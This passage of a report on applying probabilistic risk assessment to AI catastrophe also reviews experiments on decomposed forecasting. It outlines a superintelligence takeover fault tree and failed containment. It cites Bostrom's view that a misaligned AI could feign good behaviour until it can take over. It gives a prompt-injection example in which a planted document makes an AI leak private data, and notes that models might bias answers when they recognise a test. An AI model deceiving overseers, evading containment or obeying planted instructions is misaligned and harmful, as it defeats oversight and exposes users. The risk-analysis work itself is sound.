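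The known failures mostly involve scenarios or connections that the models left out. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and related systems, and found that human mistakes caused far more of them than faulty hardware. A model built from component failure rates would not include a mistake like the one in 1999, when a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed one wrong digit into the flight software and several checks had missed it.

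A PRA can find a weak point without giving an accurate probability for it. One French study found that reactors could be about as dangerous when shut down or running at low power as at full power, which led the NRC to analyse those conditions at two American plants. Engineers can also use the same model to compare a plant before and after a proposed change. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out of the difference, so the comparison can be useful even if the estimate of total risk is wrong.

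However, a falling estimate doesn't prove that accidents have become rarer. For a fleet of about 100 American reactors, the estimated chance of core damage somewhere fell from about 1% a year in the mid-1990s to 0.5% in Siu and colleagues' guide. They attribute the fall partly to safer plants and partly to changes in the models. The record of accidents is far too short to show how much each contributed.

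Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a safety margin to PRA results to cover risks that nobody has identified or taken seriously enough. They estimate that the shuttle's true risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time. For reactors, they put the true risk in 1975 at four to ten times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The upper end comes from only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which ended around the time of Chernobyl, and stopping the count just after an accident makes the rate look higher.

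The gap seems to depend on how new the technology is and how quickly people develop it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built under extreme time pressure, and about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no gap, because its designers started from an earlier rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

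## Probabilistic risk assessment applied to AI

AI is newer than the reactors and rockets were, so a list of its known dangers may leave out even more. Researchers have still borrowed the engineers' methods. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) presents a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

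The catastrophe at the top of the tree occurs only if the AI gains enough of an advantage over humanity to take over the world and then acts unsafely. Each of these steps has three conditions, and all six must hold, as with Carlsmith's premises.

| The AI gains the advantage | The AI acts unsafely |
|---|---|
| AI can improve itself into a superintelligence | People fail to give it safe goals |
| Somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process | It doesn't make its own goals safe |
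| Attempts to contain it fail | Nobody deters it from causing harm |

Building the seed AI is the arrival condition in the tree, which doesn't include dates. Barrett and Baum point out that an early date could lower the risk in one way and raise it in another. An early seed AI would probably run on slower hardware, which could make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, but people would have had less time to work out how to make it safe.

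Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities and left some of the logic open. Developers could build safety measures into the seed AI or take them during takeoff. Overall failure requires both kinds of measure to fail if either is enough on its own, but only one to fail if both are needed. Barrett and Baum didn't know which was true, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each kind has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 25% with AND and 75% with OR.

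### The first numbers

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) puts illustrative numbers on three of the six conditions, using a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to reveal those values first, because it is hard to keep up a complex set of lies. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy inferred the probabilities from each man's arguments and weighted the two positions by their own judgment of who is right.

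| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

The 25% is a conditional risk, because Baum and colleagues set the probability of each of the other three conditions to 100%, including the creation of a seed AI. They thought this probably made the figure too high as an estimate of total risk. Giving the seed AI a 50% chance instead would lower the total to about 13%.

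Averaging the two men's estimates for each condition separately also mixes their views, much as Bates's simulation mixed its respondents' answers. With equal weights, this method gives 26%, compared with 31% if one of them must be right about all three conditions.

The tree is more useful for showing how a safety measure can have two opposite effects. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment more likely to succeed, but may also give the AI less opportunity to learn human values. Suppose strict confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 51% to 40%. Baum and colleagues' product then falls only if the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals, initially 55%, stays below about 70%.

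### A procedure for assessing AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a general procedure instead of a single tree, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors through it. Assessors first record which AI system and versions they will assess and over what period, such as one year or five.

They then scan for hazards under four headings: what the AI can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm the AI could cause by making mistakes and harm it could cause by doing something dangerous well. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many dangers roughly instead of a few in depth.

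Next, assessors turn the worst hazards into scenarios, working forwards from the AI's abilities and backwards from possible harms. In one example, an AI can add outside documents to its own database. Somebody plants a document with hidden instructions, and the AI later retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends private data to an outsider.

For each scenario, assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This part of the table covers the three highest likelihoods.

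| Severity, by number of deaths | Likelihood 0.1–1% | 1–10% | 10–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 or more | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 700 or more | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 40,000 or more | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3.5 million or more | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 500 million or more | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Wide bands avoid false precision, but they hide large disagreements about the worst outcomes. If the assessment period ran to 2070, Carlsmith and eight of his reviewers would all reach level 9, although their totals range from 2% to 77%.

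The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, where a reactor assessment would add their probabilities. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 5% chance of killing at least 700 people would get level 6, the same as one such scenario. The chance that at least one of them happens is 40%, which would be level 7. (A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice.)

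### Is the date a distribution?

To estimate a scenario's likelihood, assessors split it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The procedure doesn't include a distribution over arrival dates, although its first factor resembles an arrival probability. Assessors fix the period in advance and give one likelihood for all of it. The factor's meaning also depends on which model versions they cover. A finished model either has the capability or doesn't, so the probability expresses doubt about whether testing has found everything. If the assessment also covers future versions, the capability may arrive partway through the period, in which case the date matters.

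Suppose the capability is carrying out a cyberattack on hospitals without expert help, and the period is five years. In any year when the capability exists, there is a 20% chance that somebody misuses it for the first time. That misuse has a 25% chance of killing at least 700 people. For simplicity, later attacks don't count, and all these numbers are invented.

If a finished model already has the capability, people have all five years to misuse it, and the chance that they do is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. With a 50% chance that the model has the capability, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.672 × 0.25, or 8.4%.

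Now suppose that no current model has the capability, but a future version has a 10% chance of first having it at the start of each year. The chance that it exists by the end of the period is still 50%.

| Capability arrives at the start of | Chance | Misuse by the end of year 5 | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 67.2% | 1.7% |
| Year 2 | 10% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| Year 3 | 10% | 48.8% | 1.2% |
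| Year 4 | 10% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Year 5 | 10% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.8% |

An assessor who used the 67.2% would overestimate the risk by almost half. The three-factor formula gives the right answer with 46.2%, the average chance of misuse over the five arrival dates. Like the average conditional risks in earlier examples, that figure is correct only until the arrival dates change. If the whole 50% were split equally between the first two years, the total would rise to 7.9%.

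Risks of 5.8%, 7.9% and 8.4% all fall in the same 1–10% band on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. The length of the period assessed has a larger effect. The risk in the first year alone is 0.5%, which lowers the scenario from level 6 to level 5. A one-year assessment may be enough to decide whether to release a model now, but it leaves out any danger from a capability the company expects to reach in year three.

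### Evidence for every step

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki focus on what it would take to justify each step on the path to extinction. They ask how an initial failure could spread, why nobody would stop it and why survivors couldn't recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others, and blocking one pathway may leave others open. They don't estimate the probability of extinction or use the scoring system that engineers usually include in a failure-mode analysis.

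They call the multiplication of probabilities an accounting identity and say that the resulting expression is "neither a numerical estimate nor a causal demonstration". Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, humanity has a 20% chance of permanently losing its future. The probability of both is 2%, even if the permanent loss would result from an unrelated pandemic killing the survivors. Showing that the AI catastrophe would cause the permanent loss requires a separate argument.

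The 2% also leaves out futures in which humanity loses control gradually, without any catastrophe. If that has a 3% chance of happening in the other 90% of cases, it adds 2.7 percentage points, raising the total to 4.7%. Barrett and Baum's tree would also exclude these futures, because they assumed for their model that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, count permanent loss of control as one of three existential outcomes, along with extinction and irreversible collapse.

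### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Numbers are easier to find for narrower harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that a team led by Steve Barrett (not the Barrett of the fault tree) published in 2025. The team split each type of attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods seen in real attacks. The team then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage.

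An invented example shows how these inputs combine.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 10% | 18% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $324 million |

The method takes the figures for attacks without AI from historical data where possible. For the figures with AI, the team used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI's hacking skills, and asked human experts and language models playing the part of experts how a given score would change each input. The method fits a probability distribution to their answers and runs many simulations to give a range for the yearly damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the team found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack, in some cases by giving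 attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

These results are conditional risks, because the experts estimate what happens if AI reaches a given score. A forecaster could combine them with a separate forecast of when AI will reach that score. This would separate timing from risk more clearly than most estimates of catastrophe do, because anyone can check when a model reaches a score.

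The weak point is inferring the risk of real attacks from a test score. Jackson and colleagues think human experts who understand both AI and the relevant field give the most valid answers, but few such people exist. Language models are cheap to consult, and in one cybersecurity study their estimates were consistent and changed in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate. Using AI to judge the danger of AI is also circular, and a more capable model might give biased answers if it recognised the purpose of the questions.

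### The case for and against

Writing out the steps lets people test some of them separately. Researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would count that as partial evidence for the matching step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones affect the answer enough to justify an expensive study.

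Missing scenarios are as serious a problem for AI as they were for reactors. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, and report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a danger is too large to accept, but not that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues found incomplete coverage even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks. There are no past cases of loss of control over AI from which to build such a catalogue.

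The models also handle adaptive opponents poorly. Unlike a valve, an attacker looks for ways to make a system fail, and a misaligned AI might too. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. Someone who tries 200 independent variations has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse whatever worked. A model that treats the filter's 1% failure rate as fixed would badly underestimate that person's chances. Defenders adapt as well, so models can also overestimate the risk. Most current models describe one attack against one fixed defence. Modellers could add responses by both sides, but they would need many more uncertain inputs.

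Those inputs are often connected. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the inputs are independent. That assumption is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor, with the AI's general ability as the shared cause.

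The workshop participants favoured using several models rather than one. If one safeguard ranks above another in models with different assumptions, that ranking may be useful even when the models' damage estimates differ widely. The ranking is less useful when all the models leave out the same scenario. A safeguard could rank highest because it blocks the attacks in every model, yet attackers could switch to a method that no model includes. For now, these methods are better suited to finding weak points in a known scenario than to estimating the total risk from AI.

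### Has anyone measured better calibration?

None of these papers reports a measured improvement in calibration. Wisakanto and colleagues list better calibration of expert judgment as future work, and suggest testing the method on past cases or tracking its accuracy against things people can observe. Experts reviewed the procedure, and some asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The experts' approval isn't evidence that the procedure produces accurate probabilities.

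One of the procedure's rules could even make calibration worse. When team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. This is a sensible precaution against missing a danger, but if the members' estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, always choosing the highest will make the results too high on average.

Jackson and colleagues mention that combining several models has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts, but meteorologists can compare their forecasts with the weather every day. Harford suggests starting with smaller AI disasters. This would be hard even for cyberattacks, because sources disagree about how much damage attacks cause, and records rarely show whether the attackers used AI.

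## Experiments on whether decomposition improves forecasts

Psychologists have tested decomposition since the 1970s on questions whose answers they could look up. In a typical experiment, one group estimates a number directly and another estimates its parts, which the experimenters then combine. Whether decomposition helps depends heavily on what people are estimating.

### Postcards, tobacco and wheat

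Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate up to five quantities. One was the number of postcards that Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio contest. About half the students in each class answered directly. For the postcard question, the others estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of high schoolers who took part, and the number of cards each participant wrote.

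The experimenters scored each answer by its ratio to the truth, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, working from parts gave a significantly smaller median error than answering directly in nine, and a slightly larger one in only one. It helped most on the quantities people knew least about. The two methods did about equally well on the number of American families, but for tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts.

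MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) predicted in *Judgmental Decomposition* that decomposition would help only with extreme and unfamiliar numbers. They tested 280 people on ten quantities. The table gives the average factor by which people's estimates were off.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | From parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
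| Yearly immigrants from Argentina | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
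| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved estimates of five of the six large numbers, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. It worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

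Large numbers are hard to picture. The 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too many, and later papers repeated the error. The number of cards per student is much easier to think about. But splitting a problem doesn't always produce easier parts. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as widely as about the total. Errors in the same direction also compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

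MacGregor and Armstrong also count very small probabilities as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. By that standard, splitting the question might help the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than it would help Ord. Their median probability of AI causing extinction by 2030 was one in a million, while his total was 10%. Splitting would help only if the parts were easier to judge than the whole.

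### Does splitting improve calibration?

After each estimate, MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely it was that their answer was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and were right 10.9% of the time. Those who worked from parts expected to be that close 32.6% of the time and were right 9.0% of the time. Overconfidence was therefore lower among people who worked from parts, at 23.6 percentage points compared with 28, but only because they were less confident, as slightly fewer of their answers were within 10%.

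Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked participants for probability distributions instead of single numbers, which is closer to what a forecaster does when spreading the arrival of AI over several decades. They found no improvement in accuracy or calibration from decomposition, even though, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants had rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole and had been given the US population.

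### The closest laboratory task

In all these experiments, people estimated amounts, not the chance of an event. The 1996 paper *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that come much closer. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. If A is the statement in question and B is the related event, the calculation is

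P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

This is the formula for total risk with two branches. The calculated probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's two explanations are that combining the answers evens out random errors and that it makes the results less extreme.

Neither benefit fully applies to AI risk. The formula evens out errors because it averages two conditional probabilities, so a careless answer to one affects only part of the result. But if catastrophe is impossible without transformative AI, one of those probabilities is zero, and any error in the probability of catastrophe given transformative AI produces the same percentage error in the total.

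Dividing arrival into several periods restores some of the averaging. Suppose AI is certain to arrive, with a 25% chance in each of four periods, and a forecaster's estimate of the risk for each period typically differs by eight percentage points from what they would say on reflection. If the four errors are independent, the overall estimate is typically off by only four points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 6.3 points. If a gloomy mood raises all four estimates equally, dividing the problem doesn't reduce the error at all. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for this kind of random error, and *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how finely to divide a problem.

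Less extreme answers are more accurate when people are overconfident, as they often are on general-knowledge questions, but they can be less accurate for rare events. For example, if someone correctly gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, a method that pulls the answer up to 5% makes it less accurate.

Evidence from actual forecasts is limited. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, looked for tests of multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events and found very few. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, in which most successes involved splitting a time series into components such as trend and seasonal pattern. According to the review, splitting can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. A reader objected that the evidence against decomposition was just as weak, and the author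 changed the post's title.

### Biases that splitting removes and adds

In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, a 48% chance. A third was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, so they favoured the bets they were less likely to win. They seem to have started from the 90% or 10% chance of red on each draw and adjusted too little for the seven draws.

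People who judge many events as a whole therefore tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. Combining the chances of the separate events corrects both errors. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, which comes from errors in guessing the chance of each step, because Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw and only had to combine them.

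Listing the possibilities within a category changes how likely people think it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% and 8%, so judging the causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

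People give too little probability to possibilities missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group, shown a tree with several main branches removed, should have given about 47% to cover what was missing, but gave only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Reactor engineers who left out whole scenarios also faced this problem.

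These biases can pull one person's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that someone, after careful thought, would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They could get 20% from a chain of five premises at 72.5% each, or from four separate routes to disaster at 5% each, of which only one can happen. Suppose also that they lower each premise by ten points to avoid sounding too sure, and raise each named route by half because naming it makes it seem more vivid. They also give unnamed routes only 30% of their proper weight, as in the car experiment.

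| How the question is put | Answers given | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five premises that must all hold | 62.5% each | 9.5% |
| Four named routes | 7.5% each | 30% |
| Two named routes and "anything else" | 7.5%, 7.5% and 3% | 18% |

The first two totals differ by a factor of three, even though the person's considered view is the same. The last total is nearly right because two errors happen to cancel.

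Separating the arrival of transformative AI from the risk of catastrophe leaves less room for the first kind of error, because it uses only two factors. If the same person puts the chance of arrival at 80% and the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 25%, lowering the chance of arrival to 70% reduces the overall chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 17.5%.

However, a table of arrival periods is a list, and the row for "later or never" is easy to neglect. Suppose a forecaster gives that row a probability of 30% when it should have 40%. If the risk of catastrophe given arrival by the horizon is 20%, the total risk comes out as 14% instead of 12%. One remedy is to ask whether AI will arrive by the horizon before asking when, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its expert panel in 2026.

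### Using the parts to correct the whole

A forecaster can also estimate the total risk directly and compare it with the product of the parts. If someone puts the chance of arrival at 50%, the conditional risk at 20% and the total risk at 5%, the estimates conflict, because the first two multiply to 10%. They could raise the total to 10%, cut the conditional risk to 10%, or cut the chance of arrival to 25%. Any of these changes would make the estimates consistent, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer one. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people with two estimates of the same quantity tended to settle on a value between them.

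The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that any inconsistent set of forecasts can be adjusted into a consistent set that gets a better Brier score overall, however events turn out. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how making forecasts consistent can reduce their error. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest consistent pair of forecasts is 45% for both. If the candidate wins by three points, changing to this pair reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.61 to 0.505. If the candidate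 loses, the sum falls from 0.41 to 0.405.

But the guarantee covers only the two forecasts together. If the candidate loses, moving the first forecast from 40% to 45% made it less accurate. Someone who cares about a single figure, such as total risk, could therefore lose accuracy on that figure by making all their answers agree.

Yuan and colleagues tested such corrections on forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, for 1,587 questions. They had another model write questions about related events, such as the opposite of each original event or a milder version of it, and then tried several ways of improving the original forecasts.

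| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasons for them | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts of the same event | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Small model trained without seeing the reasons | −2.7% |
| Model with no special training | +4.0% |

Both the nearest consistent set and the untrained model removed every measured inconsistency, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it, so consistency alone did little for accuracy. The best method worked mainly because the reasons behind two conflicting forecasts help show which one to change, and because the model had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions. The method doesn't handle conditional probabilities, so the result can't be applied directly to an arrival date and a conditional risk. It does suggest that a forecaster whose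 answers conflict should revisit the reasons for each before changing any numbers.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts to find out which events would change people's minds. In a conditional tree, a forecaster starts with the overall probability of an outcome, here that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then name an earlier event, estimate how likely it is, and say what the overall probability would become if that event happened. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters in this way and turned their answers into 75 questions.

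Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions by value of information, the measure the institute also used in its study of sceptics and concerned experts. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. For that date, both superforecasters and experts gave the highest rank to the question of whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting, moving freely or using the internet. If that happened, the superforecasters' risk estimates would on average become 13.4 times as high, and the experts' 1.9 times as high.

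The survey also checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. Under the same limit that applied to Carlsmith's doubling, someone whose risk estimate would become 13.4 times as high if an event happened can't consistently give that event more than a 7.5% chance. The survey asked people to revise answers that broke this rule.

The ninefold difference somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The same eight superforecasters had helped select the questions in an earlier round, whereas nobody had chosen the popular questions for how informative they were. A single strong opinion also raised the top question's result. More importantly, value of information measures how far people expect to change their minds, not whether their forecasts are right. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030 whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. That would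 test the conditional forecasts themselves, which checking for consistency cannot do.

### Tests with AI forecasters

AI systems are convenient for testing decomposition because they can make thousands of forecasts cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 500 questions about events in late 2025. A model wrote three to five subquestions for each question, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast with access to all of this material.

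| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The whole improvement came from better calibration, since the model became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, forecasts made with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, so the gain could still be luck.

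Splitting the questions may not have caused the improvement either. The forecasts with subquestions used more research, most of it from two days later, and the other forecasts didn't get the same extra effort. Gemini could also use the subforecasts in any way, so the experiment didn't test multiplying probabilities.

Splitting a forecast helps only if someone chooses good subquestions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight models propose one subquestion for each of 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They measured how far the price moved when the subquestion was answered. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Five of the eight models did not clearly beat random timing. The leading companies have since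 released stronger models.

Small differences in wording greatly changed a question's score. For a market on whether the loot from the Louvre would be returned, one model generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the market, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second scored only 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected most of the news. Definitions of transformative AI can differ far more than these two questions do.

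Dai and colleagues also told other models how the subquestions had turned out. When given the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's subquestions, those models improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. This shows the subquestions were relevant, but a real forecaster wouldn't yet know the answers.

Models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times each, then compared the points on which the forecasts disagreed with those the models had named in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. Before one game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed over things like how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier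 game. The models' lists were a bad guide to why the forecasts differed, but they may still have been useful, since a factor can be important even if every forecast agrees on it.

Some designers leave the arithmetic to a program. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, a model judges each piece of evidence separately and a fixed formula combines the judgments. The instructions for a forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) tell it to calculate chains of conditional probabilities in code, but to skip the calculation if it would have to invent the inputs, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". Under these instructions, the agent would skip the calculation for most estimates of conditional risk from AI, because the inputs would have to be invented.

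### When to separate date from danger

The experiments support splitting a forecast when its parts are easier to judge than the whole. Arrival dates are probably easier to judge than conditional risk, since forecasters can use trends in computing power and test scores. So the split should help most when much of the uncertainty is about timing, as in a forecast for the next five or ten years. If someone is 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, the conditional risk and the total risk for that date are almost the same, so estimating one is about as hard as estimating the other.

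Splitting the question also lets different people answer different parts. An expert on chip production could estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and an expert on alignment could estimate the risk of catastrophe. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest dividing work among experts in this way, but they didn't test it. The experts would have to agree on the milestone, and the alignment expert would have to estimate the risk for each arrival period.

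More steps are worth adding only if each has separate evidence, since a longer chain raises the risk of the multiple-stage fallacy. Asking forecasters for a direct estimate of the overall probability as well takes little effort and can expose a mistake. The 1996 experiments on conditional probabilities are the best support for the basic method, but they used general-knowledge questions and don't show that anyone can judge the danger of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

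A better test would use short-term questions with the same structure, such as whether an AI model will reach a certain score on a hacking test by June and, if it does, whether a certain kind of attack will follow by December. The forum post suggested that four people could test decomposition with 70 forecasts in under six hours, but 70 forecasts would be far too few to detect a modest benefit. If the true gain were the 0.009 that Bosse and colleagues measured, and scores varied as much as theirs did, an experiment would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
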